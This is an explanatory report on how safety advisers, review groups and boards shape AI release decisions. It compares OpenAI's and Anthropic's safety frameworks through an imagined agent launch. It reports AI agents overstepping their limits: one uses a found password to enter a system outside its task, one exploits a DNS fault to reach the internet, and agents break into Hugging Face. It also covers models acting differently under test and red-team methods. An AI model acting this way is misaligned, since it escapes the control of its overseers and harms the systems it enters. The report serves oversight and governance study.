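# Technical advisers' influence on release decisions at AI laboratories

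## What a release decision is and who advises on it

A release decision is a company's choice about whether to make an AI system available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. At the laboratories that build the most capable systems, technical staff test each new model and report to the leadership, and then an executive, usually the chief executive, decides. A technical adviser is a person or group with technical knowledge who makes recommendations but not the final decision. Laboratories rarely publish this advice, so outsiders rely mostly on the companies' own rules and statements, plus some press reports based on unnamed sources. Written rules are weak evidence of what a company did in a particular case.

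This section uses an imagined launch to define its terms. A laboratory has a new model ready and has told customers to expect it on Monday. The model is an "agent" that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The safety lead wants the launch stopped. His team set the model to repair faulty software in 400 test runs, and in two of them it found a password in a file and used it to enter a system outside its task. The head of sales points to signed contracts, and a competitor has its own launch due within the month. The chief executive must decide by Friday whether to release the model.

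### The options between yes and no

She can release the model on Monday as planned, or delay it while the testers find out why the two runs went wrong. She can limit access to a few dozen customers whom the company has vetted. She can add safeguards, such as a second program that monitors the agent and stops it when it accesses a password. She can keep the model inside the company for staff to use, or drop it. She can also combine several of these options, for example by launching to forty vetted customers with the monitor attached while testing continues.

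*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar range of options, including gradual release and hosted access, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. It also treats the release decision as recurring. It recommends that developers reassess the risk after adding a safeguard and, if the risk is still too high, add more safeguards, halt the release or recall a model that is already out.

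OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal review body, examines the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says these recommendations range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's 2026 model Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability, and that this called for stronger safeguards at release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

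A company can reverse a decision to host a model by switching it off, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model run, once outsiders have copied them. A limited release therefore stays limited only while the weights are secure. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

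The range of options also makes it harder to judge later whether the adviser had any influence. If the safety lead asks for a stop, the chief executive may instead choose a smaller launch, to forty customers with a monitor. His advice changed the decision only if she would have chosen differently without it, and readers are unlikely to learn that from the launch announcement.

### Who advises, and what they know

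*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that people still make the final go/no-go decision. It lists chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and responsible scaling officers, the executives who carry out a company's safety rules. A chief scientist may therefore make the decision at one laboratory and advise on it at another.

Evaluation teams design and run the tests, and they know the limits of what a result shows. In the example, they know that all 400 runs involved the same kind of software fault and that no run lasted longer than an hour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that the company's tests are proxies, since nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and it is hard to guess whether this will make it look safer or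 more dangerous. OpenAI found that models that tended to work out what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Two bad runs in 400 could therefore overstate or understate the danger. OpenAI's test scores were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in the tests tended to do better in practice.

Red teams, often part of the same staff, attack a model's safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning among their methods, and notes that a model may answer a first question properly but give harmful help after the user shifts the context. Red-teamers know how much effort went into trying to break a safeguard, but an executive who hears only that it "held" does not know whether they tried for an afternoon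 or a month.

Safety and security leads can tell a chief executive about faults in the protections around a model that test scores would not reveal. Those protections can depend on a single setting. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

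A chief scientist can judge whether more training would fix the password problem or whether the problem comes from the way the laboratory builds its agents, in which case a two-week delay would help little. An internal review group such as the SAG sees all the teams' findings together, so it may notice that the evaluators assumed the model would run with a monitor that the security staff have not yet built.

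Outside testers bring a fresh perspective and experience from other laboratories. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse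 models during training.

Outside assessors can see only what the company allows. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

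People inside a laboratory also see little of the raw record of its AI agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues, using Anthropic's published figures, report that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them. Much of what an adviser knows therefore comes through other AI systems.

### Recommending, blocking and overruling

A decision right is a recognised power to recommend, approve, block or reverse a release. For example, a laboratory's review group might read the test results and recommend that the chief executive hold the launch until a monitor can cut the agent off. If the company gives her the power to approve launches, she can reject that recommendation and let the launch go ahead. If the rules also gave the safety lead a veto, he could stop the launch even if she disagreed.

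She overrides the recommendation if she reads it on Thursday and launches on Monday without the monitor. She bypasses the group if she signs the launch on Tuesday, before it has met, when the rules required her to consult it. An override leaves a written recommendation for an investigator to find, while a bypass may leave no advice. Skipping a review is not a bypass if the rules allow it. OpenAI (2023), for instance, gave its leadership the right to decide without the SAG.

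Deference has a narrower meaning than everyday use suggests. If the person deciding on a release thinks two runs in 400 are too few to matter and would otherwise launch, but waits because her advisory group recommended it, she has deferred. If the two runs had already alarmed her, she would have waited anyway, so she and the group agreed, though customers would see the same delay.

Economists' models of organisations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. The chief executive has formal authority over the launch, but if she approves whatever the safety lead recommends because she cannot check his tests, he has real authority over it.

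How long each of them has been in post could also matter. If she took charge in the spring and he had already been there for three years, he is an inherited adviser, so she did not choose him and has seen few of his past warnings tested against events.

### History: from GPT-2 to the first safety frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman,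 Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave staff time to study each version and use what they learned to decide about the next.

OpenAI also took outside advice. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's text. OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found some talk of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May, but no direct misuse. This gave little reassurance about the most dangerous users, as Solaiman and colleagues admitted, because state-backed groups are hard to observe. By the final stage, holding the model back had also become much less effective, because determined outsiders could rebuild it from what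 OpenAI had already published, as students at two universities had done.

The staged release divided opinion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed changing the method so that a neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access, because auditors picked by the company might fear losing that access if they reported something unflattering.

OpenAI worked out its approach to GPT-2 for that model alone, but in 2023 laboratories began to write general rules. A safety framework is a laboratory's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which created the SAG. *Evaluating AI Providers’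 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after a summit of governments and companies in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features these documents share, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. With a framework, an adviser who objects to a release can point to a rule that the company wrote before the launch date was near.

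### Why internal use needs a decision of its own

Keeping the model inside the company on Friday could be risky, even though it looks like the cautious choice. This model's fault is that it uses passwords it happens to find, and a laboratory's own network contains many.

External deployment means making a system available outside the laboratory, and internal deployment means using it for practical work inside. Under OpenAI's scheme of November 2026, a model moves from research, where it runs in isolated environments, to internal and then external deployment, and staff must complete a safety review before each step. IT之家 reported that employees can give a model at the internal stage access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by task. They include any model that does privileged work, such as AI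 research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model, because the danger depends on what the model can access. A faulty or compromised model with such access could distort safety research, introduce weaknesses into code or poison the data used to train its successor.

Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that governance of that use appeared to be absent. Pistillo and colleagues, also of Apollo, now write that the year's real incidents of lost control all originated in internal deployment. They must be using the term more broadly than OpenAI does, since the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, which OpenAI's scheme would class as research. So if a laboratory's rules require advice before "deployment", somebody has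 to decide whether a large test with powerful tools counts.

When a model is used only inside the company, there are also no customers to complain and no outside researchers to notice a fault. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine, where a drug company must submit its trial plans to the regulator before testing begins, whereas AI developers' duties apply mainly from external release. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to describe how they review risk assessments as part of the "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). They must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

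Little is publicly known about how laboratories make the internal release decision. Before Anthropic opened its model Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, it set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This was a real check, but a short one for a system that would work inside the company for months. OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach the advisers.

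## Deciding who recommends, who decides and who can reverse

OpenAI's older rules, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, define who holds which power more clearly than its November post does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the framework. Most of it dated from December 2023, and the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

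The new version does not seem to have come out. On 1 September OpenAI still measured Astra against the existing framework, and its *Safety* news page lists no replacement among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. The 2025 text is therefore still the best guide to OpenAI's rules, although OpenAI considers it out of date.

### What the SAG can settle for itself

If the safety lead from the imagined launch worked at OpenAI, someone would have to decide whether the company's Preparedness Framework applied before anyone weighed his two bad runs. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only staff will use, if they are significant and mark a substantial increase in capability, and major changes to a model already in use, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG)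 makes the final decision.

The framework is narrow, though. OpenAI wrote it for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An agent that uses a password it happens to find is alarming, but under the framework it would go to the SAG only if the behaviour bore on one of those three. The safety lead's concern might belong to a different review, with different people in charge.

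If the framework does apply, the SAG reads a report on the model's capabilities. It then determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research first. Making this determination can give an adviser more influence than attending the launch meeting, because the level determines which safeguards the company must build. An underestimate at this stage can leave a dangerous model without them. No monitor was watching an unreleased OpenAI model when it broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to OpenAI having underestimated what the model could do.

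If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release, but not a flat "do not launch". The safety lead would therefore have to turn his objection into conditions, such as a working monitor and no more than forty customers. He could make them strict enough to amount to a delay. But OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which pushes him towards the smallest change that will do.

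### What OpenAI's leadership decides

The SAG's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and picks the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes the group's final decisions as needed. The framework doesn't require the chair to pass on the minority's view, so the chief executive could receive a single recommendation to launch even if the members are divided.

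Leadership has also kept its right to decide without the SAG. OpenAI explains that the group has no ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the debate. Such a clause is reasonable, because a group with no veto could otherwise create one by never finishing its review. But the clause is much wider than that reason requires. It would have been enough to let leadership proceed once the SAG had had, say, ten working days with the evidence. As written, the chief executive may decide on the first day, before the group has met. OpenAI has a separate fast track for urgent risks, in which the SAG handles a report at once and its chair coordinates with leadership.

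OpenAI promises in the framework not to deploy a model with "High" capability, the lower of its two thresholds, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG assesses whether safeguards meet this standard, but leadership can reject its recommendation. A chief executive who thinks the monitor unnecessary could therefore launch without it and maintain that she had kept the promise.

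The rule for "Critical" capability is stricter. For each of the three tracked abilities, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. As far as the public record shows, Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite, and set out the safeguards for that level in the same post. OpenAI had not committed to updating the framework first, and the safeguards may have been good. But a company that writes its standard when it already has a finished model will be tempted to fit the standard to the model.

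Record-keeping is one of the framework's better features. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. An engineer who hears that the agent has launched without a monitor could find out whether the SAG had asked for one. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. It does not promise that leadership will respond in writing to advice it rejects, although an investigator would want to see that response more than any other document.

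### What the board can undo

The framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The board's power to reverse decisions is the strongest formal power in the document because no other can override the chief executive's choice.

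The SSC might also be able to reverse leadership's decision only after the launch, because the framework sets no waiting period between decision and launch and does not oblige leadership to notify the committee beforehand. The SSC could still have a hosted model switched off, but by then customers would have built it into their own work, and each further week would make a reversal more disruptive.

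The committee also has to know that there is something to look into. Under the written rules, the SAG reports to leadership and the SSC asks leadership for information, so a warning from the advisers reaches the board through the person who may have rejected it. The SSC is free to ask routinely for every SAG recommendation, and perhaps it does. A laboratory drafting its own rules could address this with a one-sentence requirement that a copy of any recommendation the chief executive declines to follow go directly to the board committee.

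### Anthropic's two signatures

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied from May 2025 until February 2026. It gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member whose task was to reduce catastrophic risk.

Under that version, staff first tested the model. They then had to write a report arguing that the model was safely below the next capability threshold, or that the required safeguards were in place, and giving recommendations on deployment. The chief executive and the RSO together judged whether the argument succeeded and settled any questions about deployment. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any comments from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before the company proceeded.

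The RSO was more than a technical adviser, because the post's duties under the policy included approving training and deployment decisions. The RSO could also order a full assessment of a model that would not otherwise have had one. Other duties were to check that major contracts complied with the policy and that the work had enough resources, interpret unclear rules, and tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk. In the imagined launch, the head of sales would have had to show the RSO his signed contracts if they were major deployment partnerships.

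The policy did not specify who appoints the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve a launch, so that either could stop it by refusing. But the text never states this, and a chief executive in a hurry to launch might read it differently. A footnote made the problem worse by providing that, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the RSO "or" the chief executive. If the two disagreed about a launch, each could have claimed the right to interpret the policy.

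Other advisers had a weaker role. Anthropic promised to ask internal teams and outside experts for comments on each report, but mainly to improve its future methods. The two decision-makers would "likely" seek comments before deciding, but only for "high-stakes issues". An evaluator with doubts about a report might therefore not have been asked for them until the model was already on sale.

The board and the LTBT had a right to be told before a launch, which OpenAI's framework does not give its own board, but they had no express right to stop one. A board can instruct or replace a chief executive under its ordinary powers, and the LTBT selects some of the directors, but choosing directors is a slow way to influence an imminent launch. The policy also set no minimum notice period, so an email an hour before the launch would have met its terms.

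Version 2.2 did help advisers somewhat through its burden of proof. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards. Under such a rule, the safety lead would not have to prove that his agent is dangerous if nobody could show that it is safe.

But somebody must still decide whether the company has shown enough, and that can be hard. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company kept to its finding and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had earlier promised to do for models of this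 strength. The default rule thus led to extra documentation, but the people in charge still decided whether the model had reached the threshold.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Under version 2, the obvious place for an adviser's case against a launch was the report on that model. A report that covers all models gives a better picture of the total risk, but it need not appear when a launch decision is due. Version 3.3, of May 2026, refined how the company updates its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports.

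Anthropic's public log of changes has no entry on whether the joint approval by the chief executive and the RSO was kept or ended. Because the policy was completely rewritten, the missing entry is poor evidence that the old procedure is still in force, and anyone judging a launch from March 2026 onwards should check the text in force on the day of the launch. In the April update, version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. This gives an adviser weak protection, because it allows the leadership to pause but does not require it to.

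The LTBT gained the most. Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The approval power is the most useful because it prevents management from picking a friendly reviewer. According to the log's summary, however, a launch does not have to wait for a review to finish. The trustees are now much better able to find out that a decision was wrong, but they have gained no stated power to prevent it.

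### The two sets of rules side by side

The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025 with the last version of Anthropic's policy before the rewrite. It covers written powers only.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the advisers? | The chief executive or a designate appoints the SAG and its chair | Silent on who appoints the RSO |
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive and the RSO together |
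| Who learns of the decision? | The SSC has "visibility into processes", with no duty to notify it before launch | The board and the LTBT, before the company proceeds |
| Who can block a release beforehand? | No adviser | The RSO, by refusing approval, on the natural reading |
| Who can reverse it? | The board | No express clause |
| Must reasons go on record? | Yes for the SAG; leadership publishes its reasoning for major deployments but need not answer the SAG | The report must argue the case for safety; no duty to answer critical comments |
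| Who changes the rules? | Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG | The board, after consulting the LTBT |

The last row matters because a chief executive who finds a rule in her way may prefer to change it, which leaves her nothing to override. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO could only propose changes, and the board had to approve them. Anthropic also committed to publishing any new version before it took effect. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG recommends changes and leadership decides, as with launches.

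Both companies also reserved the right to lower their requirements if a competitor behaved badly. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote, where it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the United States government for regulation. The head of sales in the imagined launch could not rely on either clause just because a competitor plans to launch within the month. He would need evidence of how dangerous the competitor's model is and how well its maker has safeguarded it, which outsiders rarely have before a release.

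### Advice, joint approval or veto

Anyone who writes such rules has to decide how much power to give the adviser. OpenAI made the role advisory, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's rules came close to requiring joint approval. An adviser with a full veto could stop a launch even if everyone else in the company wanted it.

Speed is the usual argument for limiting the adviser to advice. A launch involves contracts, computing capacity and the plans of several hundred people, and a single undecided reviewer with the power to block it can hold up all of them. A delay can also be unsafe, for example when the new model fixes a fault in the one customers are already using.

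A deadline removes much of this objection. The rules can give the adviser five working days to object in writing, after which the launch may proceed. That would have prevented the filibuster that OpenAI feared, and the company would still have heard its advisers first. The deadline only works if the five days start when the adviser has received the complete evidence. Otherwise the product team can use up four of them by sending the test results late.

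Supporters of an advisory role also argue that one person should answer for the outcome. When the chief executive decides alone, the board knows whom to question if the agent breaks into a customer's network. If the RSO must also sign, she can say that she relied on the RSO's safety judgement, and the RSO can say that taking the risk was a business decision. The adviser may also speak more freely when expressing doubt does not block a launch.

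Sole responsibility is clear only if the advice the decision-maker received is on record. If nobody outside the executive suite knows what the safety lead recommended, the board cannot tell whether a bad outcome reflects the chief executive's bad judgement or bad luck, and may wrongly blame or excuse her. Joint approval can also keep responsibility clear if each person signs a different statement. The RSO could certify that the monitor works as described and that the tests support the report's claims. The chief executive could certify that she has read the RSO's statement and accepts the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, both instead had to answer the same questions.

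The case for a veto starts with the pressure on the chief executive to launch on Monday. If the agent does harm, much of it will fall on people outside the company. In these conditions advice can be easy to ignore, particularly when the public will never see it. Someone whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch may judge the two bad runs more soberly, and a veto would let that person act on that judgement.

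How much a second approval adds depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chief executive deciding alone approves 50% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that an adviser has the same error rates and that a launch requires both to agree. If their mistakes are independent, together they will approve only 25% of dangerous models, but they will stop 19% of safe ones. If both rely on the same test report and it is wrong, they will make the same mistake, and the second approval will add almost nothing. A laboratory that wants an adviser's veto to be useful should therefore give the adviser separate evidence, or at least the means to order more tests.

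Opponents of a veto reasonably argue that it may make an adviser too cautious, because he takes the blame if he approves a model that does harm, but hardly anybody blames him for the lost benefits of a model he stopped. A veto could also make him less willing to object. A safety lead who would readily write "I recommend a two-week delay" may hesitate to cancel the launch himself. The chief executive will also choose the adviser more carefully. If she can appoint him and replace him after a year, as OpenAI's leadership can with members of the SAG, she may avoid vetoes by picking somebody who is unlikely to use one.

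This last objection is the most serious, and it applies to advice as well as to a veto. Laboratories should therefore probably settle who can appoint and dismiss an adviser before they debate a veto. An adviser whom the board appoints and only the board can remove might achieve more with a right to be heard than a chief executive's appointee would with a right to block a release.

A middle course is to let the adviser stop a launch until the board has decided. In the imagined case, the safety lead's objection on Thursday puts Monday's launch on hold, and a board committee must hear both sides within, say, three days. The directors can overrule him, so he cannot use the delay to force concessions, but to go ahead she has to persuade people who did not make the promise to customers. OpenAI's board can already reverse a launch, and this arrangement would let it use that power before the launch,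 when doing so is less disruptive.

The weakness is that directors are part-time and will depend on the chief executive and the adviser for nearly everything they know about the agent. The adviser will stop objecting if the directors always side with the chief executive, and they will stop listening to him if he objects to every second launch. The arrangement probably suits a few severe risks that the company has defined in advance, with ordinary advice for everything else. Three days of the board's time seems reasonable for an agent that twice used a stolen password to leave its task.

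### What the law requires

Governments have so far mostly required companies to explain and document their decisions, as California does in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets both. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than that of the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths. It also covers loss of control over a model, including models that evade their developer's controls. The safety lead whose concern was too small for the Preparedness Framework might be able to raise it under this one.

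The framework's most useful requirement for an adviser is that, before deploying a model, OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Recommendations from the SAG and, where available, outside experts inform the document. For the imagined agent, the company might write that the risk is acceptable as long as a monitor reads every run and no customer gives the agent an administrator's password. If the monitor failed in the second week, the safety lead could point to a condition the company itself had set instead of having to reopen the whole argument about whether to launch.

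European rules also require OpenAI to revisit some decisions. For models under the EU's AI Act, the company commits to reassessing the risk and updating its report on a model as appropriate when it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Those grounds could include a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether the report needs an update. There are exceptions, such as when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases models so often that this exception could apply much of the time.

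OpenAI's legal documents have changed little about who decides. The new framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details, and OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one. Its lawyers evidently believe that a company can satisfy both sets of rules with advisers who have no veto. No court has tested the company's reading, but it fits SB 53, which requires a company to describe its decision process without prescribing whose view must prevail.

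Company boards have a larger role. OpenAI must assess its legal framework at least once every 12 months, and it presents material changes to the SSC and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversee the risks there. OpenAI does not explain whether those directors could refuse to offer a model in Europe after the chief executive had approved it, which would matter to an adviser whose objections had been overruled at headquarters.

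## Choosing advisers and protecting their independence

The safety lead in the imagined launch has the right to recommend a delay, but he may keep quiet because the chief executive can end his term on the review group in December and most of his company shares have not yet vested. A laboratory can settle the terms of advisers' appointments and shares before anyone has promised customers a launch.

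### Who appoints and dismisses them

A chief executive has good reasons to choose her own advisers. She has to rely on their judgement at short notice, and she knows the staff far better than directors who meet a few times a year. But she may find a cautious evaluator tiresome and prefer someone she considers more constructive, without meaning to weaken the advice. If this happens several times, the group will consist mainly of people who seldom object. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms, so it can make this choice every year.

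The board can check whether leadership is dropping advisers who object by comparing renewals with written objections. If leadership renewed nine of the ten advisers who backed every launch but only one of the four who opposed a launch, the directors should ask why each of the others left. The counts alone prove little, because they are small and people also leave for better jobs.

Protecting a staff adviser's seat on the advisory group does not protect their job. A laboratory could require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has advised on a release in the past year. This might shield someone who is incompetent or has leaked secrets, but the company could cut off that person's access the day it proposes the dismissal and still give the committee two weeks to decide.

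### To whom they report

An adviser inside the research division hears of a fault on the day it appears, while one in a separate office may hear of it a month later. But the insider's next promotion may depend on the person whose model he is judging. Without ordering him to hide anything, his manager can ask him to "add context" until "the agent used a stolen password in two runs" becomes "rare boundary issues, under investigation". The laboratory should keep both the testers' draft and the report that reaches the chief executive, because comparing them can reveal such changes.

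OpenAI had a similar problem at board level in May 2024, when it named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the four directors leading its new Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) also listed the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security as members. They knew the models best, and a new committee needed that knowledge. But they would have had to criticise Altman's plans in front of him, and he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September.

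### Whether they share in the gains from a launch

Laboratories pay much of their staff's income in shares, and there is a case for paying safety staff the same way. Without shares they would earn far less than their colleagues, and the best would move to other teams. Safety staff who own shares also stand to lose money if a model causes a disaster.

The vesting schedule, the timetable on which employees come to own their shares, threatens an adviser's independence more than the share price does. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety lead has $2 million in shares due to vest over the next two years, and that delaying a release by two weeks would lower the company's value by 1%. The delay would cost him $20,000, while dismissal could cost him as much as $2 million. A $100,000 bonus for launching this quarter would also tempt him more than any likely change in the share price.

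Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Under such clauses, even a former adviser whose options had all vested had a reason not to speak.

A laboratory can exclude its advisers from launch bonuses and let their shares keep vesting if it removes them for any reason other than proven misconduct. If safety staff tend to object or leave just after a vesting date, pay is probably affecting their advice.

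### Whether they can reach the board

Direct access to the board matters most when the chief executive has rejected a recommendation. But directors could end up settling every dispute between teams, and the chief executive may stop confiding in an adviser who bypasses her. Regular meetings avoid some of this. If the safety lead meets the committee every month without managers present, nobody can treat a particular meeting as disloyal. If advisers bring the board only matters that the chief executive has already raised, they probably lack direct access in practice.

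Directors must also understand the advice they receive, and OpenAI has put two specialists on its committee. The chair, Zico Kolter, headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning department when he joined the board in 2024. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government.

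Reports of Christiano's appointment differed. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The discrepancy matters less because the SSC, a committee of the foundation, oversees safety across the whole company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* overstates the SSC's power by giving it final authority over releases. Under OpenAI's published framework, leadership decides and the board may reverse the decision.

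Jordan News reports that Christiano thinks AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He is also keeping his government post, and the foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

A director like this is harder to mislead, but he still depends on management unless he has a separate source of evidence. If the imagined chief executive told her board that the agent had misbehaved in only two of 400 runs, a lawyer might be reassured. Christiano could ask how long the runs lasted and whether the agent could tell that it was in a test, and he would notice that nobody had tried the agent on a network full of passwords. But he would still be relying on management for answers, and he could not notice a problem in records that nobody had shown him. To be less dependent, the committee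 would need its own staff, the right to order a test and access to the raw records. If it has never ordered a test that management had not proposed, its expertise is probably not giving it much independence.

### Whether they may consult outsiders

Outside researchers can tell an evaluator whether other companies' agents also take passwords, and they may see faults in a test that its designers have stopped noticing. But a company has secrets to protect, and outside work also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries.

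A rule on outside contact can fail by letting secrets out or by making staff too afraid to consult anyone. Leaks may be reported in the newspapers, but the second failure is harder to notice and shows up as a fall in requests to talk to outsiders. An adviser needs to know in advance which subjects they can discuss freely and who can approve the rest, and should be able to get an answer within a day. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and contacts with outsiders were in dispute in two of those cases.

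### The dismissals of October 2026

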